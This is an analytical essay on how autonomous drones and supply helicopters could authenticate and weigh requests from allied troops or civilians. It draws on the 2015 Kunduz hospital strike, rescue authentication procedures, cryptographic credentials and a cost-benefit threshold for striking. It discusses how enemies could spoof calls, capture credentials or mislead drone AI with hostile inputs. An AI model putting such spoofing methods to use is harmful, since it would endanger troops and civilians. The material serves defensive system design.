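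Whether a drone would have kept asking depends on its designers. If they had it accept any declared emergency, it would ask fewer questions than the pilots did. If they made it wait until its own sensors confirmed the danger, it might fail troops who were about to be ambushed by an enemy its cameras couldn't see. As a compromise, the drone could spend longer asking when it sees less danger, much as the A-10 pilots in Afghanistan took more time when nobody was shooting yet. There was time to ask at Kunduz, where the F-15s were overhead for 39 minutes before the bombs fell.

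A drone could also have reported the declaration to Vollmer's headquarters at 1 a.m., giving someone there almost fifty minutes to object. They might not have objected, since Vollmer had been pressing Klein to fight the insurgents along the roads more actively.

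## The 2015 Kunduz hospital strike: a partner's request and calls to stop

Six years after Klein's strike on the river outside Kunduz, an American gunship destroyed a hospital in the city. Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), a medical charity also known as Doctors Without Borders, ran the hospital. Afghan forces had asked for air support against a different compound, about 400 metres away. MSF began phoning to ask for the strike to stop eleven minutes after the first shot, and the gunship kept firing for another eighteen minutes.

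U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016) gives the fullest account of the request, although the published version blacks out most names and many of the times. MSF (2015) described the attack as seen from inside the hospital and published a log of its calls.

### From the Afghan forces to the gunship

The Taliban captured Kunduz on 28 September 2015. Two nights later, American special forces and Afghan units fought their way back into the city and occupied the police chief's compound, expecting to stay for 24 hours. By the night of 2 October they had been fighting for almost four days with little sleep.

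That evening the Afghans told the American ground commander that they planned to raid a compound belonging to the National Directorate of Security (NDS), the Afghan intelligence agency. They believed the Taliban held it. They gave him its coordinates and asked for close air support. He agreed, as long as the support was part of the overall defence of the forces. The Afghans had no authority over American aircraft, so their request depended on him.

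He couldn't see the NDS compound, which was 500 metres away behind other buildings, and neither could his JTAC. The Afghans' descriptions reached him through an interpreter. Investigators later interviewed several members of the Afghan forces but never identified the original source.

The JTAC, on his first deployment in that job, radioed the coordinates to the gunship. Neither he nor the commander told the crew that the information came from the Afghans, or that no American on the ground could see the target. The JTAC also left out part of what the commander wanted. The commander later said he had meant the gunship to concentrate on heavy weapons and strongpoints, mainly to protect the troops. The crew heard that he wanted them to "soften the target" and destroy anything that might hinder the Afghans.

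### How the crew settled on the hospital

The gunship was an AC-130U, a propeller aircraft that circles its target and fires heavy guns from one side. It took off 69 minutes early because the aircraft protecting the ground force had used up its ammunition. The crew left without the usual briefing or any charts of protected sites. Headquarters emailed them the hospital's location, but the aircraft's data link failed. The email never arrived, and nobody checked whether the crew had received it.

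Over Kunduz, a threat from the ground pushed the gunship into a more distant orbit, where its sensors were less accurate. The coordinates led to an empty field. The crew looked for a better match and found a large compound about 300 metres away, which was the hospital. The navigator asked the JTAC whether this was the target. The JTAC checked with the commander, who checked with the Afghans, and the crew got a yes after about 15 seconds. That left hardly any time for anyone to ask what the crew was looking at, and the crew didn't give the compound's coordinates.

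The crew then had a good chance to catch the mistake. When the gunship moved directly overhead, a sensor operator re-entered the original coordinates, which this time led to the NDS compound. He told the others and said they should be certain before declaring anyone hostile. But the navigator told the JTAC only that the coordinates had led to a field, and asked for a better description.

The JTAC described an outer wall, several buildings and an arched gate on the north side. The hospital had a covered gate on its north side, while the NDS compound's only vehicle gate was on the south. The crew relied on this vague description instead of the accurate coordinates they had been given, and chose the hospital. One of them later wrote that they had known "with 100% certainty" that it was the target.

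The crew watched nine people walking about the compound and could not see any weapons. The navigator reported nine adult men, without saying what they were doing or that they seemed unarmed. The JTAC immediately replied that the Taliban controlled the compound and that the nine were therefore hostile.

### The claim of self-defence

Shortly after 2 a.m., the JTAC told the crew that the commander wanted them to attack, and gave the commander's initials as authorisation. When the crew asked which rules of engagement applied, the JTAC said self-defence, which could cover approved Afghan partners as well as Americans.

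The commander later said that he had heard heavy automatic fire and that an Afghan contact had asked him to "strike now". He believed the Taliban had pinned down the Afghan convoy near the NDS compound. In fact the convoy, which the gunship's crew had been watching, was about nine kilometres away, beside the airfield, and nobody was attacking it.

The commander therefore claimed an attack that he could not see. The crew could see that the convoy was safe, but they had not heard that he thought it was in danger. If the navigator had asked who was under attack, the crew would probably have realized that the claim was false.

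U.S. Forces-Afghanistan rejected the commander's explanation as internally inconsistent and implausible. The investigators concluded that he had really ordered fire to prepare the way for the raid, a use of fire that only the top commander in Afghanistan could approve. They also blamed the aircraft commander, who consented to the strike after watching for 68 minutes and seeing no threat. As with Klein's "troops in contact", a claim that friendly forces were in danger led to a strike, but here the pilots had evidence against the claim on their own screens.

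### The dead and the penalties

The gunship fired 211 rounds between 2.08 and 2.37 a.m., according to the American investigation. MSF estimated that the attack lasted about an hour, and some staff thought it went on until 3.15. The American times come largely from the aircraft's recordings, which are better evidence than the memories of people under fire. Explosions in the burning building, where oxygen tanks and chemicals fed the fire, may explain some of the difference. The investigators noted MSF's estimate but did not resolve the conflict.

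The hospital had 105 patients. The shells destroyed the intensive care unit and killed two patients on operating tables, and staff reported that the aircraft shot people as they ran from the main building. The first count was at least 30 dead and 37 wounded. MSF (2016) later put the number killed at 42, including 14 of its staff. CENTCOM's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan*, from the US military command responsible for the region, notes the higher figure but says nobody had independently verified it.

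The military identified 16 service members whose conduct might deserve punishment. The Washington Times (2016) reported that they included a two-star general and that one officer was suspended from command and sent out of Afghanistan. Others received reprimands, counselling or retraining. Eckel (2016) reported in *Pentagon says Afghan hospital strike not a war crime; 16 soldiers disciplined* that none of the 16 faced a court martial.

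CENTCOM (2016) acknowledged that some of the personnel involved had broken the law of armed conflict but denied that this amounted to a war crime, a term it said was typically reserved for intentional acts. The Intercept's *Pentagon Denies War Crimes Allegations in Kunduz Hospital Killings* (2016) pointed out that some interpretations of international law don't limit the term to intentional acts.

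### The calls to stop

To prevent an attack, the charity had emailed the hospital's coordinates to American and Afghan officials on 29 September, and the Americans confirmed that they had passed them on. At least 35 people in the military received the location before the strike, and the hospital had been on the American no-strike list for almost a year. The ground commander admitted that someone might have given him the coordinates during the fighting.

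When the attack began, the charity's staff in Kabul and New York had phone numbers for several offices but no way to contact the aircraft directly. Anyone on the attack frequency could have called an abort, but the people who knew the target was a hospital were not on it. The table combines the charity's log with the American investigation.

| Time | Who contacted whom | Recorded response |
|---|---|---|
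| 2.19 | MSF in Kabul phones an officer at the American special operations headquarters | He alerts the operations centre, which questions the crew |
| 2.20 | MSF in Kabul phones the Red Cross | None |
| 2.32 | MSF in Kabul phones a UN liaison office | At 2.45 the office says it has passed the message through "several channels" |
| 2.32 | MSF in New York phones a Defense Department contact in Washington | None |
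| 2.47 | MSF in Kabul texts the military about deaths and missing staff | At 2.52: "I still do not know what happened" |
| 2.50 | MSF in Kabul contacts the Afghan interior ministry | An official promises to contact ground forces |
| 2.56 | MSF in Kabul texts the military again, insisting that the strikes stop | At 2.59: "I'll do my best, praying for you all" |

Only the call at 2.19 is likely to have affected when the firing ended. It reached the right headquarters within about a minute, and staff there could radio the gunship. They asked the crew for the target's coordinates, which the crew supplied. Two minutes later, the staff asked whether any fire was hitting the "Kunduz Trauma Center to the south". The crew said no and reported that all of it was hitting the T-shaped building or its compound.

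The T-shaped building was the trauma centre. Headquarters had asked about a hospital to the south of the target, which made it easy for the crew to give a sincere but disastrous answer. The two sides were using different names for the same place, and comparing coordinates would have revealed this immediately.

Headquarters staff had some reason to be confused. They thought the Afghans were raiding a prison in the south of the city, and were watching it with a drone. The failed data link kept them from seeing what the gunship crew saw, and with fighting all over Kunduz, they could not easily tell who was hitting the hospital. But they could have asked the crew to stop firing while they found out.

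U.S. Forces-Afghanistan gives two different times for when headquarters realised the crew was hitting the hospital. One finding gives 2.25. In the detailed narrative, an officer checked the location with the charity and returned to the operations centre at 2.33 to say, "You're hitting the Trauma Center." Headquarters still had to go through the ground commander and then the JTAC, who told the crew to cease fire at 2.38.

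The gunship had fired its last round at the hospital a minute earlier. CENTCOM credits the ground commander with halting the strike, but the call may have spared the hospital only the one round left in the overheated gun. The JTAC had at first told the crew to fire that round into the compound too. If headquarters knew at 2.25, an immediate order to the crew to stop could have prevented up to twelve minutes of shelling.

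Nobody seems to have told the charity that the gunship had stopped, and its staff were still pleading for a halt at 2.56. The reply at 2.52 came at least nineteen minutes after headquarters realised what was happening.

### Keeping the facts attached to a request

A relayed request can keep its authority but arrive without the facts needed to judge it. The gunship crew received a building description, a commander's initials and the name of a rule, but did not learn who had seen the target, how recently, or whom they were defending.

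A drone could require those facts to accompany the request. Its software could label the coordinates "from Afghan forces, not seen by the JTAC" and not count a repeated claim as independent confirmation. It could also send back the coordinates it was aiming at. In Kunduz, this would have revealed the 400-metre error more than an hour before the shooting started, if someone on the ground had compared the two positions.

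Image recognition might not have helped, because a program searching for a walled compound with a gate on the north side might have chosen the hospital, as the crew did. The safer rule is to hold fire whenever the coordinates and the description match different buildings.

The drone could also test a claim of self-defence by asking who was under attack and comparing the answer with what it could see. This would sometimes delay help for troops whose attackers were out of its view. But the convoy was not in danger, and at its planned speed of 12 kilometres an hour it was still about 45 minutes from the compound.

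The no-strike list is another check. CENTCOM says that American aircraft now have it on board before take-off, so that a broken data link matters less. But the list can be incomplete. The charity had reported four sites in Kunduz, and only the trauma centre was on the American list at the time of the strike. The military added the other three almost three weeks later. People at an unlisted clinic would still need some way to ask for an attack to stop.

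### Should a machine obey a civilian's call?

A right to ask for a halt is of little use unless the request can reach someone able to stop the weapon. After the strike, the military gave the charity a direct contact for its command centre in Afghanistan. This is an improvement, but a request would still have to pass through people who may not know which aircraft is responsible.

A machine could shorten that route. A hospital could register its location and a few phone numbers in advance. When someone there reported an attack, the command centre would automatically send the hospital's coordinates to every armed drone in the area. Each drone would compare them with its own target, and any drone firing at that spot would pause and notify its commanding unit. Nobody would have to work out whose weapon it was before the drone paused, and the caller would not need a military radio. The drone would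 pause before its commanding unit had investigated, which headquarters failed to ask the gunship's crew to do.

An enemy would try to exploit this. Fighters could steal a registered phone or force a doctor to make the call. They could fire from beside a hospital and then report that it was under attack, or make false reports to find out whether a drone was overhead. In 1967, someone posing as a district chief in Ninh Thuan got an air strike cancelled using only a radio and a plausible story.

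The best protection is to limit what a caller can stop. The call should pause fire only at the registered site, for perhaps five minutes, and leave the drone free to keep watching and defend troops elsewhere. The location should come from the register rather than the caller, so that a fighter could not protect his own command post by calling it a clinic. An operator could resume the attack after checking the site, but would have to record the reason and answer for the decision.

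The call could be genuine even if enemy fighters were found at the site. MSF estimated that about 20 of the patients were wounded Taliban. Two days before the strike, an American official had asked MSF whether Taliban were "holed up" in its facilities, and MSF had truthfully answered that it was treating some. Wounded fighters in a hospital are not lawful targets, and the American investigation found that the strike killed and injured only non-combatants.

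The decision is harder when soldiers really are under fire from a registered site. Even a short pause could get them killed, and a system that never allowed an exception would encourage the enemy to use hospitals as firing positions. A drone could keep firing if it saw the weapon threatening the troops and had no other way to protect them. A general statement that the Taliban controlled the building should not be enough.

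Civilians in ordinary houses, by contrast, have no registered location and may not have a working phone. If one does get through, a machine that detects no immediate threat to friendly troops could reasonably pause and pass the call to a person. When troops are in danger, there is much less reason to trust an unknown caller, and some honest callers will not be believed in time.

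## Rescuing isolated troops: how a stranger proves who they are

Rescue forces often have to decide whether a voice on the radio belongs to a missing soldier or an enemy. Some of their methods would also work for a drone that gets a call from a patrol it cannot identify.

On 3 April 2026 a shoulder-fired missile brought down an American F-15E over Iran, and its two crew members ejected. Rescuers reached the pilot quickly, while the second officer hid in a mountain crevice. His beacon gave the Americans a position. He had also sent a short religious message by radio, which President Trump remembered as "Power be to God" and a defence official as "God is good". According to Axios' *Trump says U.S. feared Iran trap during F-15 crew rescue* (2026), the message made officials suspect that the Iranians had captured him and were sending false signals to lure in rescuers. People who knew him said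 that he was religious and would naturally say such a thing.

Sources quoted in KTVU's *Inside the daring rescue of airman behind enemy lines* said officials feared that the beacon's signal was a trap until the CIA ruled this out the next morning. A military official quoted in The Irish Times' *'We got him'* (2026) said it took hours to find the officer and confirm it was him. Officials also had to work out whether he was alone, surrounded or already a prisoner.

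They had good reason to be careful. Slayton (2026) reports in *Air Force colonel recounts 'Dude 44' rescue that put almost 100 troops* that the rescue effort put almost 100 American troops on the ground in Iran and that the Americans lost several more aircraft. If the signals had been false, those troops could have flown into an ambush. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Recovery of Personnel in a Hostile Environment* (2025) requires rescuers to authenticate a missing person before pickup, even when they have precise coordinates.

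### Questions only the missing soldier can answer

Before anyone goes missing, troops fill in an isolated personnel report, or ISOPREP, which contains a four-digit number and a few statements about their own lives that an enemy would struggle to discover. US Pacific Command's instructions, *Personnel Recovery*, also require two photographs, one of the full face and one of the right profile.

The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's rescue manual, *Personnel Recovery* (2015), explains how to use these facts without giving them away. Rescuers start with only two facts from the report and keep the rest for later attempts. They never ask for a whole item. If the soldier's number is 8147, they might say "subtract your third digit from your first digit" and expect to hear "4". If one of the statements describes a three-legged yellow Labrador named Lucky, they might ask what colour the soldier's first dog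 was.

A single question is a fairly weak test, because an impostor asked for the sum of two random digits could guess nine and be right one time in ten. The answers also reveal the secret faster than they appear to. In the manual's examples, the first and third digits differ by 4 and add up to 12, so anyone who overheard both answers could work out the digits, 8 and 4. This is one reason NATO wants its rescue centres to keep track of which authentication facts have been used or compromised.

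The soldier also needs proof, because an enemy can pose as a rescuer to draw someone out of hiding. Rescuers can prove who they are by stating a personal fact about the soldier, such as "your first dog had three legs". If the enemy is already making false calls, rescuers can tell the soldier to obey only instructions that come with a correct sum of digits from the number.

Troops without an ISOPREP can use codes headquarters issues for a day, a week or a month. If the word of the day is BOXER, the rescuer says that its third letter is X and asks for the second. The soldier answers "Oscar", which shows that both know the word. Revealing one letter at a time makes the word last longer, but an enemy who overhears both letters has few five-letter English words left to try. Random letters would be safer but harder for a frightened person to remember.

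Rescuers also use visual signals and, where they can, biometric data such as fingerprints. They check the person's identity again when they meet. In May 1999 Serbian forces shot down Lieutenant Colonel Dave Goldfein, an American F-16 pilot. According to NATO, his wingman helped authenticate him from the air, and the team that landed beside him authenticated him again before loading him into the helicopter. The helicopter was on the ground for about 20 seconds, so a second check can be quick.

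Software could do much of this well, including choosing a question, checking the answer, recording which digits it had used, and passing that record to other aircraft. But a drone should not carry everybody's personal facts, because an enemy who captured it could then impersonate all of them. It would be safer for headquarters to send two facts about one missing soldier when the drone needs them. This requires a working link, and without one the drone may have only the word of the day.

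A drone would have had difficulty interpreting the message in Iran alone. The message was unusual, and the explanation was the officer's character, which his colleagues knew but which might not have been described in his file. The best thing a drone could do with a message like that is send the recording to people who know the caller.

### Captives and bait

A prisoner can still correctly answer a personal question, such as the colour of his first dog, so a correct answer doesn't show that he is free. The Joint Chiefs of Staff therefore want authentication to establish that the person is friendly and also "not under duress", meaning that nobody is forcing them to talk. Their list of codes includes a duress number, which a captive can mention in conversation to warn rescuers without alerting the captors.

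A drone that receives a duress number should keep talking as though nothing had happened. It should alert its commanding unit, refuse to fire, and avoid any sudden change in its flight. If it broke off the conversation or turned away at once, the captors might realise what the prisoner had done.

Even a free and honest caller can draw rescuers into a trap. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that North Vietnamese troops often held off killing the survivors of a crash or an attack because they knew helicopters would come for them. In one case, a special forces sergeant near the border with South Vietnam called for help, as the troops around his team expected. He would have passed any authentication check. AP's *The Helicopter That Got Away* (1972) describes another case, in Quang Tri, where North Vietnamese troops tried to lure in a rescue helicopter but died when the Americans saw through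 the ruse.

A drone can go in first, look for guns around the caller and ask its questions from close by. If the call is a trap, the enemy destroys a drone instead of a helicopter and its crew. The main risk is to the person in hiding. NATO warns that the methods used to find and contact isolated people must never give away their position, and a drone circling over one hillside might do that.

### What a cryptographic key proves

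A radio or tablet can prove its identity in a fraction of a second, without anyone remembering a number. In the simplest arrangement, the tablet and the drone hold the same secret key, a long random number. The drone sends the tablet a new random number as a challenge. The tablet combines the challenge with the key in a calculation that is practically impossible to reverse, and sends back the result. The drone does the same calculation and checks that the results match.

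The key is never transmitted, and the challenge is different each time, so an enemy who records the exchange cannot reuse it. A spoken abort code, by contrast, is secure for only one use.

Shared keys are a serious risk on drones, which often crash or get shot down in enemy territory. An enemy who extracts the key from the wreck can impersonate every tablet that uses it. Public-key cryptography avoids this by giving each tablet its own private key. The tablet also carries a certificate, a short file in which its army vouches for the tablet, gives an expiry date, and signs digitally. The drone needs only the army's public key to check the signature, and an enemy can't use that key to impersonate anyone.

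In either arrangement, the drone can verify which tablet answered, but not who is holding it. A PIN or fingerprint lock will stop a thief, but it is less useful against captors who also hold the soldier. It can also lock out a medic who picks up a dead officer's tablet to call for help. Personal questions test the person, so they work best alongside the tablet check, though a captor with both the tablet and its owner might pass both.

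Designers also should not assume that data from an authenticated device is safe, because hostile inputs can mislead the AI software that guides some drones.

### Captured and expired credentials

An expiry date limits how long an enemy can use a captured tablet, but it also limits how long an isolated soldier can use their own. The officer in Iran waited 50 hours for rescue, according to Slayton. A credential that lasted 24 hours from take-off would have expired more than a day before the rescuers arrived. One that lasted a week would have remained valid well past his rescue, but an enemy who captured it on the first day could have used it for almost a week.

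An expired credential is still evidence of identity, because somebody once issued it to a real soldier. The drone could ask the caller personal questions while it observes the area and relays the call, but it should not fire based on that credential.

If a unit knows it has lost a tablet, its army can cancel the tablet's certificate early by adding it to a revocation list. But it is hard to get the updated list to a drone that has lost its network. Suppose a drone loads the list at 8 a.m., an enemy captures a tablet at 10 a.m., and the tablet's unit reports the loss at noon. With a good link, the enemy has about two hours to exploit the tablet. If jamming cuts the link all day and the certificate expires at midnight, the enemy has 14 hours.

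Other aircraft or nearby troops could pass the drone a newer list by short-range radio. It wouldn't matter much who delivered it, because the drone could check the army's signature, and a serial number would prevent anyone from passing off an old list as a new one.

The drone should do less as its list gets older, rather than refuse every request once the list is out of date. With a list from an hour ago, it might consider a range of requests, but with one from yesterday it might only observe, relay messages and ask questions. If it refused every request, the network failure that led the patrol to call it directly would also cause it to refuse them. An enemy could also disable the emergency exception just by jamming.

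Soldiers can help by destroying their codes and devices before capture. NATO tells planners to include instructions for this, by type of device and in order of priority where appropriate. But a soldier who wipes a tablet too early can no longer call for help.

### Allies who do not share keys

The patrol in the opening example belongs to a different army from the drone, so the drone may have no way to check the patrol's certificates. The two armies can fix this without sharing any secrets by exchanging public keys before the operation, which lets the drone check signatures from both. They would still have to agree on message formats, which allied units to accept, and how to exchange revocation lists, and a partner that joined recently may not have done any of this.

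Allied forces could also fall back on the word of the day. The Joint Chiefs of Staff tell planners to consider how to release such codes to multinational forces that need them. Each army that receives the word makes it more useful but also more likely to leak. Units sometimes invent local codes, which the manual discourages because they cause confusion.

ISOPREPs could also be used to check identity if the drone still has a link to its own headquarters. The headquarters could ask the patrol's army for one or two facts about the patrol leader and send them to the drone. This would be slower than checking a certificate, but it would work between armies that had never exchanged keys. Some allies may be reluctant to hand over such details in bulk. Belgium's reservation to the NATO doctrine, for example, states that it may delete its people's ISOPREP data itself once they have left the theatre.

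### How certain a machine should be

None of these checks gives certainty, so designers must decide how much doubt to accept for each kind of request. Let p be the probability that a request is both genuine and correct, B the benefit of acting on such a request, and C the harm of acting on any other, with B and C both measured against refusing.

If the machine acts, it has a chance p of producing the benefit B and a chance 1 − p of causing the harm C. Acting is better than refusing, on average, when

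pB > (1 − p)C.

Adding pC to both sides gives p(B + C) > C, so the machine should act when

p > C / (B + C).

The earlier thresholds for obeying aborts and requests to fire follow from the same rule.

In this invented example, helping the patrol is worth 10 units, whichever kind of help it asks for. Wrongly sending the drone to look behind a ridge does 5 units of harm, because other troops lose their lookout for a while. Wrongly striking a house does 200 units of harm. The drone should then observe if p is above 5/15, or about 0.33, and strike only if p is above 200/210, or about 0.95.

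Suppose the drone's software receives 1,000 requests, 990 genuine and 10 from impostors. The authentication check passes 98% of the genuine requests and 5% of the impostors' requests. Suppose also that only 90% of genuine requesters are right about the target, since a real ally can be wrong, as Klein was at Kunduz. The table compares this with a worse case, in which 200 of the 1,000 requests come from impostors and 90% of those pass because the impostors have captured credentials.

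| | Few impostors | Many impostors with captured credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine requests | 990 | 800 |
| Requests from impostors | 10 | 200 |
| Genuine requests that pass | 970.2 | 784 |
| Impostors that pass | 0.5 | 180 |
| Chance that an accepted request is genuine | 0.9995 | 0.81 |
| Chance that it is genuine and right about the target | 0.90 | 0.73 |

In the first situation, the drone shouldn't strike, even though the identity check works almost perfectly. Nearly every caller it accepts is genuine, but only about 90% of genuine callers are right, because some make honest mistakes. A better identity check therefore couldn't raise p above about 0.90. The drone needs separate evidence about the target, from its own sensors or from someone else who can see the house.

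In the second situation, identity is also a problem. Suppose the drone adds a personal question that 95% of the remaining genuine callers and only 10% of the remaining impostors answer correctly. The chance that an accepted caller is genuine rises from 0.81 to about 0.98. The chance that the caller is both genuine and right about the target is about 0.88, which is still too low for a strike. The question also turns away about 39 more genuine callers.

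In the first situation, about 20 genuine callers fail the check, compared with between 9 and 10 impostors, so about two in three rejected callers are genuine. Even allowing for mistakes about the target, p is about 0.61, well above the threshold for observing. In the second situation, p is about 0.40, which is still just high enough. By these numbers, a drone that ignored everyone who failed authentication would abandon many real soldiers it could at least have observed.

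### What the formula leaves out

The result depends heavily on C, the harm of a wrong strike, and people will disagree about its value. With p at 0.90, the formula permits the strike if C is below about 90 units instead of 200. A patrol that expects to die in the next ten minutes might choose a lower figure than the people living in the house. Neither kind of loss can be measured neutrally in units, so whoever sets the numbers makes a moral decision before the drone takes off. The law of war applies whatever the formula gives, so a high p is not enough to make a strike lawful.

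Designers should assign a greater harm to false requests than to honest errors, instead of using a single figure for C. An honest soldier who misreads a map may send a bomb into an empty field. An impostor will choose the most damaging target available, such as the American team's own position at Di Linh in 1967. Assigning a greater harm to false requests raises the threshold when impostors are common.

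The probabilities are even less stable, because enemies adapt. If the 5% pass rate came from an exercise, it reflects how well that exercise's impostors performed, and real ones will keep trying until something works. They will also learn which requests the drone accepts easily. If it will fly off to look behind a ridge for almost anyone, an enemy can send it there just before attacking the convoy the drone is guarding, and a wrong observation then does far more than 5 units of harm.

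The requests are also not independent of each other, since one captured tablet could send fifty in an afternoon, and many tablets might depend on the same stolen key. The software should therefore look for patterns across requests, such as the same credential being used in two distant places within a few minutes.

The formula also compares only acting and refusing, but the drone can often ask another question or wait for its headquarters to answer. How long it should wait depends on how quickly the benefit of acting is shrinking.

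## Autonomous supply and evacuation vehicles called by troops on the ground

In December 2017, a US Marine corporal used a tablet to call in an unarmed autonomous helicopter that brought supplies. He had learned how to do this in 15 minutes or less.

The corporal belonged to the force testing the helicopter, and the organisers had given him the tablet. DVIDS's official account, *Autonomous flight*, calls the person holding it "the designated operator". This was delegated access, which a force grants in advance to people it chooses, rather than an emergency exception open to outsiders. An allied patrol without a tablet could not have called the helicopter, even if it urgently needed water or evacuation.

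### The Navy's self-flying helicopter

The Office of Naval Research, which funds science for the US Navy and Marine Corps, began the Autonomous Aerial Cargo/Utility System (AACUS) in the 2012 fiscal year and planned to spend $98 million on it over five years. Supply convoys and cargo helicopters in Iraq and Afghanistan had often come under attack. The Marines were already trying out an uncrewed cargo helicopter, the K-MAX, in Afghanistan, but its controller needed flight experience. Mary Cummings, who managed AACUS, said in Seffers's *Robocopters Reduce Resupply Risk* that she wanted people with "no aviation background" to be able to call an aircraft and have it respond.

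AACUS was a kit of sensors and software that engineers could fit to existing helicopters. Aurora Flight Sciences, a Boeing subsidiary, put it on a Vietnam-era UH-1H "Huey". The user supplied a coordinate, and the helicopter landed within 50 metres of it, according to AIN's *Aurora Proves An Autonomous Huey Can Work; U.S. Marines Testing Next* (2017). The software picked the exact spot from laser scans and camera images.

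*Autonomous Flight-Test Data in Support of Safety of Flight Certification*, by Costello, Jewell and Xu, gives the rules for choosing a landing spot. The spot had to be about 20 metres from any obstacle, on ground sloping less than three degrees. If something moved into the landing zone during the approach, the software had to break off and fly an escape route. The testers checked this by driving a golf cart into the zone.

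### The demonstration at Quantico

The Huey flew three scripted missions on 13 December 2017 at Marine Corps Base Quantico in Virginia, supplying Marines in mock villages. Defense Daily describes the first as a simple flight and landing, and the second as similar but over a route with more trees. On the third, an obstacle was in the landing zone. The Marine with the tablet waved the helicopter off, and it planned another route and landed safely.

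The Office of Naval Research's *Special Delivery* (2017) adds that a Marine entered a no-fly zone at the last second and that the software then chose an alternative landing site by itself, but does not say where. It is unclear whether this happened in 2017, because the Office of Naval Research's *Robocopter* (2014) describes the same incident in almost the same words as part of two earlier demonstrations. The 2017 release still says that "the helicopters arrived quickly", although only one Huey flew. Both releases also mention the 15 minutes of training, but Corporal Christopher Osterhaus, who operated the tablet at the 2017 event, separately said that he understood the system within five to 15 minutes.

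The no-fly zone is a good example of a power that an untrained person can safely hold. The Marine could rule out an area without knowing how to fly, and the software had to find a safe landing site elsewhere.

### Who decided what

| Who | What they controlled at Quantico |
|---|---|
| Marine with the tablet | What to bring, where and when; launching the helicopter once cleared; waving it off |
| Marines and technicians at the base | Loading the supplies and preparing the flight |
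| Safety pilot on board | The engine; clearing the launch; taking over the controls if necessary |
| Software | The route, avoiding obstacles, and the exact landing spot |

The launch took two people. In *Marine Corps Shows Off Drone Helicopter for Cargo Ops* (Cox, 2017), safety pilot Jason Jewell said that he switched the system on and radioed the Marine to clear him for launch. The Marine then started the flight from the tablet. The Huey's flight certificate required a safety pilot, who was ultimately responsible for the flight.

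Jewell did not touch the flight controls in the air that day, but he had stepped in two days earlier. Costello and colleagues report that the software had chosen two landing spots that met every requirement, but one was too close to a road and the other too close to people on the ground. The software had stopped searching as soon as it found a spot that met the requirements, so Jewell switched it off and picked a better one.

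Aurora's patent application, *Autonomous Cargo Delivery System* (Paduano, Wissler and colleagues, 2015), gives the main base more control than it had at Quantico. The base uploads the routes and orders the launch. An operator at the outpost marks where the helicopter should land. If the software finds that place unsuitable, it proposes another, and the operator can approve it, choose a different one, wave the helicopter off or abort the mission. If the operator does nothing for a set time, preferably 10 to 30 seconds, the helicopter may abandon the mission.

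Treating silence as a refusal would keep the helicopter from landing at an outpost the enemy had just overrun. It would also send the helicopter away from a medic who was too busy with a casualty to look at a screen. That would be acceptable for a water delivery. For an evacuation, it would be better for the helicopter to circle and repeat its request, which the design already allows after a wave-off.

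### The Marine Corps experiment

In spring 2018 the Huey went to Twentynine Palms, a Marine Corps base in the California desert, for a large training exercise. The flights were part of a wider experiment in how new technology could help supply Marines (Jewell, *Autonomy Experimentation in an Operationally Relevant Scenario*, 2019). The test team had scripted everything at Quantico, but for the 15 flights in California, Marines chose the landing zones to suit the exercise. A May flight delivered 520 pounds of supplies to them, including water, petrol, meals and a cooler standing in for urgent cargo such as blood, according to Aurora Flight Sciences' *AACUS makes first operational cargo delivery to US Marines* (2018).

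Costello and colleagues later assessed 21 flights from the two bases as if they had been formal safety certification tests. The six flights at Quantico included 33 autonomous landings with no safety problems. But the researchers concluded that the software "lacked the judgment a pilot uses" when it met conditions nobody had planned for, such as an unfamiliar type of obstacle or several faults at once. Jewell, one of the three authors, worked for Aurora, so the criticism came partly from within the company.

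The software is now eight years old, and current AI would probably recognise many more kinds of obstacle. But the software chose a poor landing spot beside the road even though it had detected the ground correctly. Such mistakes are likely to be more common when strangers call in an emergency, since nobody will have surveyed the place or briefed the caller.

### Black Hawks and the Marines' next supply helicopter

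Later tests used the Black Hawk, a larger helicopter that its maker, Sikorsky, has adapted to fly with or without pilots. In one 2022 test, a Black Hawk with nobody on board was carrying a load on a sling when a controller at the landing site redirected it. The controller had it release the load and then land to collect a dummy representing a casualty. Defense Advancement's *Unmanned Black Hawk Helicopter Flies Autonomous Logistics & Rescue Missions* reports that the controller took over with a secure radio and a tablet.

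In August 2025, a National Guard sergeant who was not a pilot directed a Black Hawk during an exercise in Michigan after less than an hour of training. He planned a supply mission from a Coast Guard boat on Lake Huron, 70 nautical miles away. On another flight, which simulated a medical evacuation, an untrained soldier gave the commands from inside the helicopter. A safety pilot was on board for every flight, according to The War Zone's *Pilot-Optional UH-60 Black Hawk Put To The Test*, although Lockheed Martin's *U.S. Soldier Becomes First to Plan and Execute Autonomous Black Hawk Missions* (2025) describes the aircraft as "fully under the control" of a soldier.

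This Black Hawk can take instructions from several people during one flight. Ramsey Bentley, a Sikorsky business director, told The War Zone that one operator could send it off and another could take command when it arrived. A formal handover procedure would have to settle which of them was in charge at any moment. Bentley also said permissions and authorisations were up to the customer, so the technology does not determine whether a soldier from another unit could be the second operator.

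The Marine Corps is looking for a helicopter of this kind through its Aerial Logistics Connector programme. Members of the programme's team have used a tablet to order a Black Hawk eight miles away to take off and bring them a load, according to Lockheed Martin's *Demonstrating MATRIX Flight Autonomy to the U.S. Marine Corps*. Airbus's competing aircraft is an uncrewed version of its Lakota helicopter, first demonstrated in 2024.

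Allies have started to train together with smaller supply drones. The U.S. Army's *From ammo to CASEVAC* describes a trial in South Korea in which American troops and a Royal Navy squadron practised delivering supplies soon after a call for support. This training is a useful start, but it does not give one ally's patrol the right to summon the other's drone.

### Ground robots in Ukraine

Ukraine uses ground robots in combat and on a far larger scale. Its manufacturers delivered 15,000 to frontline units in 2025, up from 2,000 in 2024, according to the Modern War Institute. A Ukrainian officer quoted in Small Wars Journal's *The Robot Medics of Ukraine's Frontline* (2025) said that 47% of robot missions involved delivering supplies or evacuating soldiers. Small explosive drones, which a pilot steers through an onboard camera, have made it almost impossible to send armoured ambulances.

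Remote operators direct these evacuations, usually from a robot unit within the brigade. In January 2026, operators from the 47th Mechanized Brigade brought out three wounded soldiers at once. ArmyInform's *Evacuation of three wounded using a UGV* (2026) reports that rain and fog hid the robot but forced the operators to steer it blindly by coordinates.

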